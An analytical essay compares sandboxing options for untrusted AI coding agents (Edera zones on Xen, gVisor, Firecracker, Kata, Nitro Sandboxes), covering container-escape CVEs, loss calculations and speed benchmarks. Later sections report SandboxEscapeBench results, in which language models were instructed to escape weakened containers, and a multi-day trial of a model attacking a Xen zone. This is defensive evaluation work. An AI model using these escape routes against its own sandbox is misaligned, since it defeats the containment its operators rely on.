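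The arrangement protects the key from an agent that merely prints its environment variables, but not from the attacker in Moore and Zenla's threat model. The agent and its helper share a guest kernel, and an attacker who controls that kernel can read the helper's memory. Edera explicitly makes no promise about isolation between containers in one zone. If the agent exploits the kernel, a zone therefore protects the helper no better than an ordinary pod does.

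If the helper ran in a separate pod, it would have its own zone and kernel. The attacker could still send it requests but could not reach the key itself. The later section on stolen credentials covers the limits on those requests.

Edera runs each pod in its own zone by default, but it can also put a group of pods, or a whole Kubernetes namespace, in a single zone. Any inventory row that covers the pod then covers the whole group. Anyone assessing an existing setup should check this setting before assuming each agent has its own kernel.

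### Seven past escapes

Moore and Zenla analyzed how their design would handle seven container escapes from 2022 to 2024: CVE-2022-0185, CVE-2022-0492, CVE-2022-0811 (cr8escape), CVE-2022-0847 (Dirty Pipe), CVE-2022-23648, CVE-2024-0132 and CVE-2024-21626 (Leaky Vessels). They conclude that a zone stops all seven. They explain three in detail and do not report testing any exploit against a running zone.

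CVE-2022-0492 was a fault in control groups. The kernel failed to check that whoever used one sensitive setting had the right administrator privileges. In an ordinary container, an attacker could use the flaw to take control of the host. In a zone, the control groups belong to the guest kernel, so the attacker gains control of a machine that runs only the attacker's own pod. Field Effect, a security company, reports that on 2 June 2026 the US government's cybersecurity agency added the flaw to a list of those under active attack. Three days later, the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *High-Severity Vulnerability in Linux Kernel* (2026) confirmed that attackers were using it to escape containers on unpatched systems.

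Dirty Pipe let a process change the kernel's copy of a file that the process had permission only to read. Linux keeps recently used file contents in a page cache in memory, and all processes on the machine use the same cached copy. A change made from one container can therefore affect programs in another or on the host. Each zone's guest kernel has its own page cache, so the altered copy stays inside the zone. Moore and Zenla instead explain that the guest cannot write to its own page tables and so cannot map memory that belongs to others. That is correct for PV mode, but the separate cache is a simpler explanation and also applies to PVH.

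In Leaky Vessels, the runc flaw that Rashidi described, the runtime failed to close one of its references to the host's files before it started a container. A leaked host reference has no meaning inside a zone, because the zone's file system belongs to a different kernel.

The last of these explanations is the least complete. Only three of the seven flaws were in the Linux kernel. The other four were in programs that set up containers on the host (CRI-O, containerd, NVIDIA's container toolkit and runc). Edera removes the shared kernel but still has programs of this kind, including the image unpacker and the file-sharing service whose faults it fixed in August 2026. Moore and Zenla predict that zones will not be vulnerable to this class of attack in future. Their prediction is sound for flaws in the guest's own kernel, but mistakes in host programs could still produce the same result.

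The seven-out-of-seven result is also weak evidence of how often a hypervisor fails. Moore and Zenla chose flaws in Linux and excluded flaws specific to other isolation techniques, so no flaw in Xen could have appeared in the table.

### A shared-kernel flaw of 2026

At the end of April 2026, the security company Theori disclosed Copy Fail (CVE-2026-31431), which breaks the same assumption as Dirty Pipe. It lets an ordinary user become root by changing the cached copy of a file they are only allowed to read. iTnews' *'Copy Fail' Linux privesc bug lay dormant in kernel since 2017* traces the flaw to three kernel changes between 2011 and 2017, each harmless by itself. One short program exploited the flaw without modification on every distribution Theori tested.

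Container namespaces do not help, because they change which files a process can see but leave the whole machine sharing one page cache. *Copy Fail* (Im, 2026) describes how an attacker can use the flaw to get from a Kubernetes pod to root on the host. The University of Toronto therefore told its administrators to patch Kubernetes nodes, container hosts and other shared Linux machines as soon as possible (*"Copy Fail" Linux kernel LPE and container escape*, 2026).

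A related pair of flaws, called Dirty Frag, followed in May, and one of them had no official patch when the details became public. Edera's *Dirty Frag* argues that an attacker who exploits them in a zone becomes root only in that zone. The reasoning is the same as for Dirty Pipe, and it is convincing. Edera concedes that Kata Containers, a competing open-source system that gives each pod a small virtual machine, confines the attacker in the same way.

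Two of Edera's other statements need correcting. It says the processor's extended page tables keep memory separate, but Edera's usual mode, PV, does not use them. It also says the response to such an attack is simply to restart the pod. A restart clears the altered files from the guest's memory, but it does not cancel an API key the attacker has already copied or undo a change the attacker has already pushed.

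### Counting the expected loss

A small calculation shows how much of the damage a stronger boundary prevents. Suppose a node runs 30 pods and an attacker has taken over one of them. Let *e* be the probability that the attacker goes on to take the whole node. The first pod is lost in any case and the other 29 are lost with probability *e*, so

expected pods lost = 1 + 29*e*.

Reducing the chance of escape, *e*, from 0.5 to 0.01 cuts the expected loss on the node from 15.5 pods to 1.29, or by about 92%.

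Suppose the first pod can also use its network access and credentials to reach ten outside systems, such as a code host, a package mirror and a database. If each counts as one unit of loss, the totals rise to 25.5 and 11.29, and the stronger boundary now prevents only about 56% of the loss. Of the remaining 11.29 units, 10 come from this outside access, which does not depend on the kernel.

This version slightly understates the benefit of the stronger boundary, because an attacker who takes the node also gets the neighbours' credentials. If each neighbour's credentials open two further systems that nobody else on the node can use, the expected loss rises by 58*e*.

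| What is counted | *e* = 0.5 | *e* = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Pods on the node | 15.5 | 1.29 |
| Pods and the agent's ten outside systems | 25.5 | 11.29 |
| The same, plus two outside systems for each neighbour | 54.5 | 11.87 |

On these numbers, the boundary prevents 78% of the loss, much of it in accounts that belong to other teams, but it leaves the agent's own ten outside systems exposed. Reducing *e* from 0.01 to zero would reduce the loss by less than one unit, while cutting those systems from ten to two would reduce it by eight.

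The owner can also change the number of neighbours. Google Cloud suggests that cluster operators might keep untrusted outside code off nodes that process sensitive information. If the agent shares its node with only five other pods, the expected loss is 3.5 pods even at *e* = 0.5. Putting several pods in one zone increases the expected loss. If the agent's zone holds five pods, including its own, all five are lost together, and the same formula gives an expected loss of 5.25 pods at *e* = 0.01, up from 1.29.

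The two values of *e* are illustrations, not measurements. The probability depends on the attacker's skill, the pod's settings and above all the date. For an ordinary container, 0.5 was probably too low on an unpatched node in the week after Theori disclosed Copy Fail, and may have been much too high once that node was patched. The value for a virtual machine can't be zero either. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Linux Kernel Privilege Escalation to Root Vulnerabilities Tracker* includes Januscape, an escape from the KVM hypervisor that became public in July 2026. Januscape affects KVM, not Xen, but it shows that attackers can sometimes get through a hypervisor boundary. The section on judging the boundary covers the escape rates researchers have measured.

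The formula also treats every pod and every outside system as equally valuable, but a production database may matter more than all 30 pods together. An owner who uses the method in earnest should replace the units with rough costs and give each outside system its own probability of loss, since a read-only key to a public code library is not worth much to an attacker.

### When one flaw opens every node

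An average can hide the difference between many small losses and one very large loss. Suppose an attacker has taken over one pod on each of 100 nodes, and each node has 30 pods. This is plausible for coding agents because a single poisoned library on the package mirror could reach all of them within a day.

All the nodes run the same build of Xen, so an exploit that works on one will usually work on the rest. If there is a 1% chance that the attacker has such an exploit, there is a 99% chance that the attacker takes no nodes and a 1% chance that the attacker takes all of them, with all 3,000 pods. If each escape instead succeeded independently with probability 0.01, the attacker would have a 63% chance of taking at least one node but almost no chance of taking more than a handful. The expected number of neighbouring pods lost is 29 in both cases. The shared exploit is far worse for an organisation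 that could recover from losing one node but not the whole cluster.

Ordinary containers have this problem too, as Copy Fail showed, and probably more often, because attackers have more ways to reach a shared Linux kernel. Zones make a flaw in Linux, the more common event, much less serious, but a rarer failure can still affect everything at once.

Repairing a hypervisor flaw is also slower than updating a guest kernel. Edera ships Xen as part of the node's system image, so the operator has to build or obtain a new image and replace every node. For some flaws, Edera suggests a patched guest kernel as a stopgap. That may stop an attacker who is still confined to the container, but an attacker who already controls the guest kernel can undo the patch.

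Running more zones does not reduce this risk, because they all depend on the same hypervisor. Spreading workloads across clusters reduces it only if the clusters differ in something the attacker needs. The clusters might use different hypervisors, or one might run the agents while another, which the agents cannot contact, holds the most valuable data. A second hypervisor means more software to patch and more expertise to maintain, so a separate data cluster is more practical for most owners.

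## Choosing between containers, gVisor, microVMs and zones

In the loss calculation, *e* is the chance that an attacker gets from one pod to the whole node. It depends largely on which code the pod can send input to and how much power an attacker gains by taking over that code. Edera's zones are one of several ways to keep an agent away from the host's kernel, and the table compares them with the main alternatives.

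| System | What the workload can address | What has to work correctly | What the node needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardened container | The host kernel's system calls, except those a filter blocks | The host's kernel and the container runtime | Any Linux machine |
| gVisor | Sentry, a program that stands in for the kernel | Sentry, and the part of the host's kernel that Sentry can call | Any Linux machine |
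| Firecracker | A guest kernel, then KVM and a handful of virtual devices | KVM, the host's kernel and the Firecracker process | Processor virtualization extensions |
| Kata Containers | A guest kernel, then KVM and the devices of whichever monitor the operator chose | KVM, the host's kernel, that monitor and Kata's own host programs | Processor virtualization extensions |
| Edera on Xen | A guest kernel, then Xen and the services that handle the zone's packets, disks and files | Xen and the control domain | A node that boots Xen; no extensions in PV mode |

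### Hardened containers and gVisor

A hardened container is an ordinary container stripped of everything its workload doesn't need. It has few capabilities, a strict system-call filter and no access to host directories. The system calls it still allows go to the host's kernel, so a flaw in one of them is as dangerous as it is with an ordinary container. But a hardened container starts quickly and runs on any Linux machine at almost full speed.

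Several agent products accept that exchange. OpenHands, a coding-agent platform, runs its sandboxes on Sysbox, a container runtime that maps root inside the container to an ordinary user on the host. OpenHands recommends a separate pool of nodes for the sandboxes, so an attacker with a kernel exploit could reach other sandboxes on the node but not the machines running its own services. According to InfoQ (2026), Cloudflare also uses containers for its sandboxes and runs small jobs in a lighter mechanism inside a JavaScript engine.

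On a developer's own computer, Claude Code sandboxes the agent with Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux. As with ordinary containers, the machine's own kernel enforces the limits. The agent can write only inside its workspace and has no network access by default. Anthropic reports that the sandbox cut permission prompts by 84%, which matters because users were approving almost every prompt anyway.

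gVisor, which comes from Google, puts a program called Sentry between the workload and the host's kernel. Sentry intercepts each system call and carries it out itself, as a kernel would. Edera's *Minimal Is No Longer Enough*, which compares the main isolation systems, says Sentry reimplements about 200 calls. Sentry needs the host's kernel for some of its work, but a seccomp filter limits what it can ask for. An attacker who exploits a flaw in Sentry therefore gains an unprivileged process on the host, and needs a second flaw, one that this process can reach, to take over the node.

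Edera correctly objects that the host's kernel is still shared. It also argues that a software boundary is inherently weaker than a hardware one, but this is less convincing because Edera's usual mode itself relies on Xen's software to check every change to a zone's page tables.

Anthropic chose gVisor for claude.ai to protect its own infrastructure and keep customers apart. Claude runs code there on Anthropic's servers, and each session gets a temporary file system. Before launch, Anthropic focused its review on the newer parts it had built around gVisor, because gVisor and seccomp had already withstood well-resourced attackers for years. Google's agent sandbox for Kubernetes also uses gVisor, and a sample design from AWS Labs runs agents in gVisor on dedicated nodes. These companies can all run virtual machines at scale, so their choice is some evidence that gVisor is adequate for many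 agents.

gVisor's main costs are speed, because an intercepted system call takes longer, and compatibility. Google Cloud's *GKE Sandbox* warns that some applications do not work well in it. It also says that gVisor does not stop every flaw in NVIDIA's drivers, though it still protects against Linux kernel flaws when a pod uses a GPU. Operators should not let sandboxed pods take turns on one GPU, because the card does not fully isolate them from each other.

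### Firecracker, Kata and the monitor

A virtual machine on KVM also needs a program on the host called the virtual machine monitor. KVM keeps the guest's memory separate and lets the processor run the guest's instructions, while the monitor sets up the machine and supplies its devices. When the guest kernel writes to the control registers of an emulated disk or network card, the processor pauses the guest and the monitor simulates the device's response. An attacker who controls the guest kernel chooses everything the monitor reads from the guest, so a bug in the monitor can let the attacker escape the virtual machine.

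Firecracker is Amazon's monitor for microVMs, and its developers kept it small by giving it few devices. Northflank, a cloud company, lists six: a network card, a disk, a device for returning unused memory to the host, a channel to the host, a serial console and a minimal keyboard controller. A helper called the jailer and a seccomp filter restrict the Firecracker process. An attacker who takes over that process still has to get past the host's kernel to control the node.

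According to Northflank, a competitor that uses Kata, the agent products E2B, Fly.io Sprites and Vercel Sandbox all use Firecracker and cannot sandbox GPU work, because Firecracker cannot pass a GPU through to a guest. Amazon also uses Firecracker in its Lambda MicroVMs, which start from saved snapshots. AWS's *Using Lambda MicroVMs as a sandbox for Claude Managed Agents* describes a setup in which Anthropic hosts the model and the loop that decides what to do next, while the agent's commands run in a microVM that the customer controls.

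Kata Containers connects Kubernetes to a separate virtual machine monitor, so that each pod runs in its own virtual machine. The operator chooses which monitor to use. Edera gives rough sizes for three of them: 2 million lines of C for QEMU, 100,000 lines of Rust for Cloud Hypervisor and 50,000 lines of Rust for Firecracker. QEMU can emulate USB controllers, sound cards, displays and obsolete PC hardware, none of which a coding agent needs. QEMU is often Kata's default, and it may run as root.

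Two clusters running Kata can therefore offer very different protection. An attacker who escapes through QEMU running as root controls the node, but escaping through a jailed Firecracker gives control of only one restricted process. An owner told that a platform uses Kata should ask which monitor it runs and under which user account. Cloudfleet's *Kata Containers* says its service uses Cloud Hypervisor. Microsoft offers Kata on Azure as Pod Sandboxing and warns that memory and processor limits may behave in unfamiliar ways there, especially for large workloads.

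Other agent products use virtual machines without Kata. Azure's dynamic sessions run on Microsoft's Hyper-V hypervisor. Docker Sandboxes also run workloads in virtual machines. Docker's *Enable NVIDIA GPU passthrough* describes experimental support for giving a sandbox a whole GPU that nothing else is using.

Claude Cowork, the product with the file-upload problem, used the hypervisors that Apple and Microsoft supply with their operating systems. The virtual machine caused two practical problems. At first the whole agent ran inside it, so any failure while the machine was starting made the product unusable. Anthropic then moved the agent's control loop out and left only code execution inside. Corporate customers also found that their security software, which monitors processes on the host, could not monitor those in the guest. Anthropic now lets administrators export event logs, but acknowledges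 that this is not live monitoring. A team that adopts zones should expect the same limitation in any tool that monitors the host's system calls.

### Virtualization extensions and Amazon's own sandboxes

Firecracker and Kata need the processor's virtualization extensions, and Edera argues for PV mode largely on the grounds that these are hard to get in the cloud. Moore and Zenla's price comparison overstates the difficulty because it sets a whole bare-metal server against a small slice of one. A $4-an-hour server running 100 pods costs 4 cents per pod per hour. The price is a serious obstacle for a team with three agents, but it becomes a minor one as the number of agents grows into the hundreds.

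According to Data Engineering Decoded's *AWS Finally Unlocks Nested Virtualization*, ordinary Amazon virtual machines can now expose hardware virtualization extensions, so a customer can run KVM inside one. PV mode still has an advantage on clouds that don't allow this and for workloads that nesting slows too much.

In November 2026 Amazon launched Nitro Sandboxes, which AWS says give each container, Kubernetes pod or task the boundary of a hardware-isolated virtual machine. As with Edera, a one-line change turns the feature on for a pod, according to AWS. Vaughan-Nichols (2026) explains in *AWS Rolls Out Nitro Sandboxes* that the sandbox runs beside the customer's rented machine, not inside it. The sandbox takes some of that machine's processors and memory, and Amazon's Nitro hypervisor keeps the two apart. Networking and storage code runs on separate computers in the same enclosure. The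 design therefore avoids nested virtualization and does not rely on the rented machine's Linux kernel to separate the pods. For Amazon's customers, this answers two of Edera's main objections to KVM.

InfoQ's *AWS Nitro Sandboxes Put Each EKS Pod in its Own MicroVM* (2026) lists three limits of the sandboxes: no GPU passthrough, at most five sandboxes per virtual processor, and half the compute on instances with simultaneous multithreading (SMT), in which each processor core runs two threads. Amazon doesn't charge extra for the feature, but customers on SMT instances pay about twice as much for each unit of work.

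Vaughan-Nichols tells readers they can trust the new feature because Nitro has been in use since 2017. That record covers the hypervisor but not the new software that creates and manages sandboxes, and in Anthropic's experience, new code can fail even when the hypervisor is dependable. Saidi's *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* presents further evidence for the hypervisor from Amazon's work on formal verification, which means proving mathematically that code meets a written specification. Such a proof is stronger evidence than years without a known failure, but it covers only the properties in the specification.

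### Whether removing the monitor makes a zone safer

Edera argues that a zone is safer than any virtual machine with a monitor, however small the monitor. Its main example is CVE-2026-5747, a flaw in Firecracker that Anthropic reported to Amazon in April 2026. An attacker with root in a guest could crash the Firecracker process and might have been able to run code on the host. Amazon patched the flaw quickly, and it affected none of Amazon's services.

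An AI model found a serious flaw in Firecracker even though its developers are highly skilled, they write in Rust, which prevents many memory errors, and their code has handled billions of Lambda requests. Edera argues that small programs used to be safer because human reviewers could eventually examine all of the code, but a model can now examine 50,000 lines in hours and will find the remaining flaws faster than anyone can fix them. Edera's remedy is to have no monitor. A zone exchanges structured messages with the host through shared memory, and nothing on the host emulates a device.

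Part of this argument is right. Attackers cannot exploit code that isn't there, and device emulation has a long record of flaws, mostly in QEMU. Moore and Zenla also cite 2023 research that broke the isolation of Kata and Firecracker through operations they forward to the host's kernel. Xen handles memory operations, the most sensitive ones, without involving Linux.

If an AI model can search every interface that Firecracker offers for vulnerabilities, it can search Xen's too. By Edera's counts, Xen has about 360,000 lines of code, seven times as many as Firecracker, and is written in C. Firecracker also depends on KVM and the Linux kernel, which makes its total trusted code larger than Xen's, but a guest cannot reach most of it. Edera concedes that Xen has had vulnerabilities in its grant tables, event channels and memory management, all of which a zone uses directly.

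Avoiding device emulation also matters less than Edera suggests. A zone still needs disks and a network, and the back ends in the control domain have to check the addresses and lengths that the guest supplies. Firecracker's devices do much the same. They follow virtio, a standard for guests designed to run in a virtual machine, and pass most data through queues in shared memory. Xen avoids the emulated hardware through which a virtio guest configures its devices, which is where the April flaw was. This removes one class of mistakes, but software outside the zone still has to interpret hostile input. Edera itself names errors in handling the shared-memory buffer as the kind of bug to expect in its message channel.

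Edera's comparison is weakest on what an attacker gains from a successful exploit. Each Firecracker process serves one virtual machine, and the jailer confines that process. Edera counts it as an escape target that zones don't have. But every zone on a node sends messages to the same protect-daemon, which creates and removes all of them, so exploiting a flaw there would give an attacker far more than control of one jailed process. Edera's plan to split up the control domain addresses this problem better than the lack of a per-machine process does.

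Experience is another argument for KVM. Firecracker runs Amazon's Lambda and Fargate services, Kata has years of use on several clouds, and Edera grants that its own product has less production history. Wide use gives researchers a reason to look for flaws and gives operators practice in patching them, but it does not remove the flaws, as the Januscape escape from KVM showed. Xen also has a long history. Researchers described it in 2003, and Moore and Zenla point to its use in cars and aerospace. The gap in experience is therefore mostly in Edera's own services, where the company fixed the file-sharing faults of August 2026.

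Edera also graded itself and competing systems on their readiness for AI-driven attacks. It gave itself the only A, Firecracker B+, Kata with Cloud Hypervisor B, Kata with QEMU C+, gVisor C and standard containers F. The criteria favor systems without a monitor, so the grades add no evidence for Edera's argument. The ranking is plausible at the extremes. A zone is a much stronger boundary than an ordinary container, and probably stronger than Kata with a QEMU that runs as root. Architecture alone does not show whether a zone is stronger than a well-confined Firecracker, so an owner can reasonably choose between them based on hardware, patching and support.

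KVM is clearly ahead of Xen in confidential computing, in which the processor encrypts a virtual machine's memory so that even a compromised hypervisor cannot read it. Edera acknowledges this in an article, and also that zones on KVM will not have the same security features as zones on Xen.

### What the boundary costs in speed and memory

Moore and Zenla measured Edera against Docker, gVisor, Kata and Firecracker in 2025. They used one rented bare-metal machine with an 8-core Intel Xeon processor and 16 GB of memory, ran each test five times and reported the average. Most tests used four virtual processors and 4 GB of memory. They booted the machine in turn with plain Linux and KVM, Edera in PV mode and Edera in PVH mode, and ran Docker and gVisor under all three.

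| System | Start-up (ms) | Processor test (events per second) |
|---|---|---|
| Docker on plain Linux | 571.6 | 367.8 |
| Docker on the Edera PV boot | 381.0 | 329.0 |
| Docker on the Edera PVH boot | 378.8 | 276.6 |
| gVisor on plain Linux | 684.4 | 366.9 |
| Kata Containers | 1,913.0 | 366.7 |
| Firecracker | 2,421.8 | 183.8 |
| Edera PV | 1,120.8 | 360.0 |
| Edera PVH | 2,516.8 | 359.4 |

The headline start-up penalty of 740 ms is the difference between the zone's 1,121 ms and Docker's 381 ms on the machine booted with Edera. Compared with Docker on plain Linux, the gap is 549 ms. Someone replacing an ordinary Docker node with an Edera node would see the smaller gap, while someone who already has an Edera node and is choosing between a container and a zone would see the larger one.

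Docker started a third faster with a hypervisor beneath it, which is strange because nothing in Xen should cause that. The two set-ups probably differed in something else, such as the host kernel's version or settings, but Moore and Zenla do not explain the result. Because the two baselines differ by 191 ms, comparing start-up times to the nearest few milliseconds is meaningless.

The processor result, 2.14% slower than Docker, uses the other baseline, Docker on plain Linux. Against Docker on the PV boot, the zone was 9% faster. For both headline results, the other baseline would have made Edera look better. Ordinary containers kept on an Edera node could run slower, since the table shows that Docker lost 11% of its speed under PV and 25% under PVH.

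Some of the paper's summary claims don't match its data. Moore and Zenla write that Edera in PVH mode outperforms Kata and Firecracker on processor and memory operations, yet Kata was 2% faster than PVH in the processor test. gVisor on plain Linux was also faster than both kinds of zone, as expected, because the test checks for prime numbers and makes few system calls for gVisor to intercept.

Firecracker's score is weak evidence of how fast it runs when configured well. It is almost exactly half of Docker's, which is what a guest would achieve with two of its four processors idle. The researchers suspect that Firecracker made poor use of its processors, and say that the software connecting it to containers did not allow finer settings. Their start-up time for Firecracker also covers the whole container, whereas Firecracker's developers report only the time to boot the virtual machine.

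System calls were a zone's weak point in PV mode. Creating a process with the fork call was 41.8% slower than in Docker. Forking copies or changes many page-table entries, and in PV mode Xen has to check those changes. In PVH mode, where the guest writes its own page tables, fork was 169% faster than in Docker, and Kata and Firecracker were faster still. A virtual machine should not create processes almost three times as fast as the bare machine it runs on. Differences in kernel configuration are a more likely cause than isolation, so the PVH figure is no reason to expect an agent to run faster in a zone.

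A coding agent spends much of its time installing packages, compiling and running tests. The nearest equivalent in the benchmark is a build of the Linux kernel, in which a zone was 5% slower than Docker but reportedly 59% ahead of gVisor and 52% ahead of Kata. Firecracker could not complete the test because of its memory demands. The build uses fork heavily, so 5% is a better guide to an agent's slowdown in PV mode than 41.8%. The reported memory allocation is doubtful, because every system supposedly had 16,384 MB, which is all the memory the machine had, and the control domain needs some of it.

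The web-server test gave 15 ms for Docker, 18 ms for Edera and 220 ms for gVisor. Moore and Zenla call Edera's result comparable to Docker's, although it is 20% slower and their target was 5%. gVisor's slowness is a serious drawback for a busy server, but it would matter much less for an agent that mostly waits for a language model.

Start-up time matters more when the owner starts zones often. An extra 0.55 seconds is negligible if the agent uses one zone for a half-hour session, but the delay adds up to about 110 seconds if the platform creates a new zone for each of 200 commands. Moore and Zenla suggest starting zones in advance and leaving them idle with almost no memory until someone needs them. Lambda MicroVMs address the same problem with snapshots.

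The benchmark measures how fast memory is but not how much each zone uses. Edera's component guide lists 64 MiB per zone, so 30 zones need about 1.9 GiB, or 12% of a 16 GB machine, before any agent runs. Cached files can add to this. Containers that start from the same image can share one cached copy of a compiler or library, while each guest kernel keeps its own. If 30 agents each read 300 MB of the same tools, the copies could take up to 9 GB, compared with 300 MB for one shared copy. The guest kernels can discard cached files when they run short of memory, but then have to read them again if they are needed. Edera can also move memory between running zones, which helps on a node where only a few agents are busy at a time.

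The vendor's employees produced all these speed figures on 2025 software, and later releases have changed at least the start-up of PVH zones. In an afternoon, a buyer can get a better answer by running the agent's own dependency update and test suite in an ordinary pod on a plain node, in an ordinary pod on an Edera node and in a zone, then comparing total times and peak memory.

### A procedure for choosing

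The owner can work through these questions in order, using the inventory of what root inside the workload can reach.

1. Would control of the node give the attacker anything new? If the agent runs alone on a virtual machine that exists only for that job, and the machine holds no other secrets, a hardened container is enough. The cloud provider's hypervisor already separates the job from everyone else. A container is usually also enough for an agent that can call only a few fixed functions and cannot run commands, because an attacker would first have to break one of those functions.

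2. Does the agent run its own commands on a node with other people's workloads? Then it should not share the host's kernel directly. A separate kernel is the normal answer. gVisor is a reasonable alternative if the node has no virtualization extensions, the owner cannot install a hypervisor and the agent's tools work in it at an acceptable speed.

3. Which separate kernel does the platform support? On Amazon's cloud, Nitro Sandboxes are the obvious first candidate for work without a GPU, provided that the loss of compute on SMT instances is acceptable. On nodes with virtualization extensions, Kata with Firecracker or Cloud Hypervisor is a well-tested choice. Edera in PV mode fits best where the extensions are missing or the owner wants one system across several clouds. GPU work needs Edera, a version of Kata whose monitor supports passthrough, or a machine of its own.

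4. Does a neighbour hold something whose loss the organisation could not repair, such as a key that signs its software? Then the agent belongs on a separate machine, whichever boundary surrounds it there. The same applies if the agent's job is to find exploits, since it may turn them on the boundary.

In the fourth case, AWS's *Enhancing Kubernetes workload isolation and security using Kata Containers* is less strict. It gives the example of a team that compiles code and signs it with a highly secure key, and proposes running such work in Kata. This keeps out an attacker who has only a Linux kernel exploit, but side channels between virtual machines on the same node and hypervisor flaws remain possible. An untrusted agent is the workload most likely to look for either.

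A separate rented machine protects better against side channels than a separate zone. AWS's *The EC2 approach to preventing side-channels* says the company's design never lets two customer instances share a processor core's threads or its nearest caches. That rule doesn't cover two zones inside one instance, which Amazon treats as a single customer machine, so it is up to Xen and the operator to keep them off the same core. Owners who don't want to manage more nodes can use Fargate, where, according to AWS, pods don't share a kernel, processor, memory or network interface.

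The coding agent in the running case installs packages as root and shares its node with 29 other pods, so it needs a separate kernel. If one of those pods signs the company's releases, the owner should move that pod to another node before choosing between a zone and a microVM.

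## Judging whether the zone boundary holds

No one has published a measurement of the escape probability *e* for an Edera zone. An owner has to estimate it from a benchmark of container escapes, a trial in which an AI model attacked a zone, an outside audit and the public record of flaws in Xen. The benchmark has the most striking figures, but it barely tests the hypervisor.

### What SandboxEscapeBench measured

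*Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain et al., 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, describes SandboxEscapeBench, a set of 18 container set-ups in which the researchers each time planted a known weakness. Four weaknesses are in Kubernetes and the software around it, eight in the container runtime or the container's privileges, and six in the Linux kernel. The researchers gave each model a command line inside the container, usually with root access, and told it to retrieve a line of text from a file on the host. The host was itself a virtual machine, so a model that escaped the container still had another boundary around it.

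The first round, in March 2026, covered nine models. Each model had five attempts at each scenario and could use 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of text a model reads and writes) per attempt. An expert rated the scenarios from 1 to 5 for difficulty, and two others rated them again independently. Claude Opus 4.5 had these results:

| Difficulty | Scenarios | Time an expert would need | Successful attempts |
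|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 6 | Up to 30 minutes | 30 of 30 |
| 3 | 7 | 30 minutes to 2 hours | 14 of 35 |
| 4–5 | 5 | 30 minutes to 2 hours | 0 of 25 |

Marchand and colleagues report a success rate of 49% overall, 40% at level 3 and zero at higher levels, which implies the model succeeded every time at the two easiest levels. GPT-5 did about as well, at 50% overall. Smaller models did much worse, with Claude Haiku 4.5 at 18% and the open model GPT-OSS-120B at 16%. GPT-5.2 scored only 27%, but it stopped early in 92% of its failed attempts, so its score reflects persistence as well as skill.

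Newer models soon did better. With a budget of 100 million tokens per attempt, Claude Mythos Preview solved every scenario at least once in five tries. It succeeded in 84% of its 90 attempts, and in all 14 failures it had crashed its own sandbox. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 66% of attempts, with 31 failures. Some of the improvement over the first round may come from the budget, which was forty times larger.

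Every container had a weakness that the researchers knew to be exploitable, so none of these figures is an escape rate for a well-configured container. Several containers ran old kernels with flaws that Linux developers fixed years ago. The models had instructions to escape, and nobody was watching for an attack. The overall rate also depends on the mix of scenarios, and the same models would have scored higher if the researchers had included twice as many easy ones.

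Known weaknesses contribute *w* × *s* to *e*, where *w* is the chance that a container has such a weakness and *s* is the chance that an attacker who looks for it succeeds. The benchmark measures only *s*, and the operator largely determines *w*. If *s* is 0.84 and one container in ten in a cluster has such a weakness, *e* is at least 0.084.

In other ways the figures may understate the danger. During development, models found four routes the researchers had not intended, two of which used default login credentials left on the virtual machine. Many attempts cost only about a dollar, so an attacker can afford to repeat them. Edera quotes the paper's statement that up-to-date, correctly configured containers are appropriate for current models, but in the revised version Marchand and colleagues advise developers to treat plain Docker isolation as insufficient by default.

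### Edera's rerun of the 18 scenarios

Edera tested zones against the scenarios on a live Kubernetes cluster at Amazon. Edera's *Container Escape Benchmark* lists 16 as blocked, one as mitigated and one as exposed. The exposed scenario involved a host directory that the pod's configuration mounted into the zone.

Edera says at one point that it ran every scenario, but it ran only 14 live and assessed the other four on paper. Those four depend on a kernel version or a runtime component that Edera does not use. Edera correctly points out that its default guest kernel, version 6.16, is too new to have the old kernel flaws. But an ordinary container on an equally new host kernel would also be safe from them, so this is not evidence that the zone boundary holds. A better test would run a vulnerable guest kernel, let the exploit succeed, and check whether the attacker could then reach the host.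 By design the damage should stop at the zone, but a live test would catch mistakes in how Edera connects the zone to the host.

The 14 live scenarios do provide that kind of check. Edera's test pod had every Linux capability and was configured to share the host's processes. Edera did not apply that setting, and the pod could list only its own two processes. The pod used its administrator powers to change sensitive kernel settings, but the changes affected the guest kernel, not the host's. These results are useful to a buyer because careless integration can expose the host even when a product's hypervisor is sound.

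Edera's headline claims go further than the test results support. Edera writes that language models "escaped Docker 18 times", but 18 is the number of scenarios in which an escape from Docker is possible, and no model solved any of the five hardest scenarios in the March round. Edera also writes that the expected escape rate for language models falls from about 50% to zero in a zone. It reports whether known techniques worked against a zone, but gives no success rate for models that attempted the scenarios in one.

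A larger limitation is that Marchand and colleagues excluded hypervisor escapes. All 18 scenarios attack the shared kernel, the container runtime or the configuration. Almost any product that gives each pod its own kernel should block most of them, even if its hypervisor is weak. The rerun therefore supports choosing a zone over an ordinary container, but it does not help in choosing between a zone and a microVM.

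### A model with root and several days

Edera's other experiment tested the hypervisor boundary. The company gave Claude Opus 4.6 root in a privileged zone on the same cluster, along with documents on Edera's architecture, and told it to read a file on the host. The only rule was that the zone could have no host directory mounts. Edera's staff answered every question the model asked. The model worked for days, examining xenstore, the grant tables, the hypercalls and the message channel, but did not get out of the zone.

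This is better evidence than the rerun because the model was looking for new flaws and had more help than most attackers get. The result makes it less likely that the boundary has a flaw that a model of this strength can find and exploit within days. It doesn't show that no such flaw exists, and one trial can't establish a low escape rate. If each independent trial has a chance *p* of ending in an escape, then even when *p* is 0.5, a single trial will end without an escape half the time. After *n* trials without an escape, the data rule out only values of *p* above 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), at 95% confidence.

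| Independent failures, no success | Escape rates the data rule out |
|---|---|
| 1 | Above 95% |
| 5 | Above 45% |
| 29 | Above 10% |
| 299 | Above 1% |

It would therefore take about 299 failed trials to support the value of 0.01 used in the loss calculation. A trial that lasts days provides more evidence than one quick attempt because it contains many ideas, but those ideas are not independent because they all come from one model attacking one set-up.

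The same model has found a real flaw in Xen. In April 2026 the Xen Project published *grant table v2 race in status page mapping*, an advisory that does not rule out privilege escalation or harm to the whole host. CIRCL (2026), Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, lists Claude Opus 4.6 as the discoverer and credits Rafal Wojtczuk with recognising that the flaw was a security issue. The flaw affects PVH guests but not PV guests, so a PV zone would have been safe from it. Even so, the discovery shows that a model may fail to escape from one zone and still be able to find flaws in the hypervisor.

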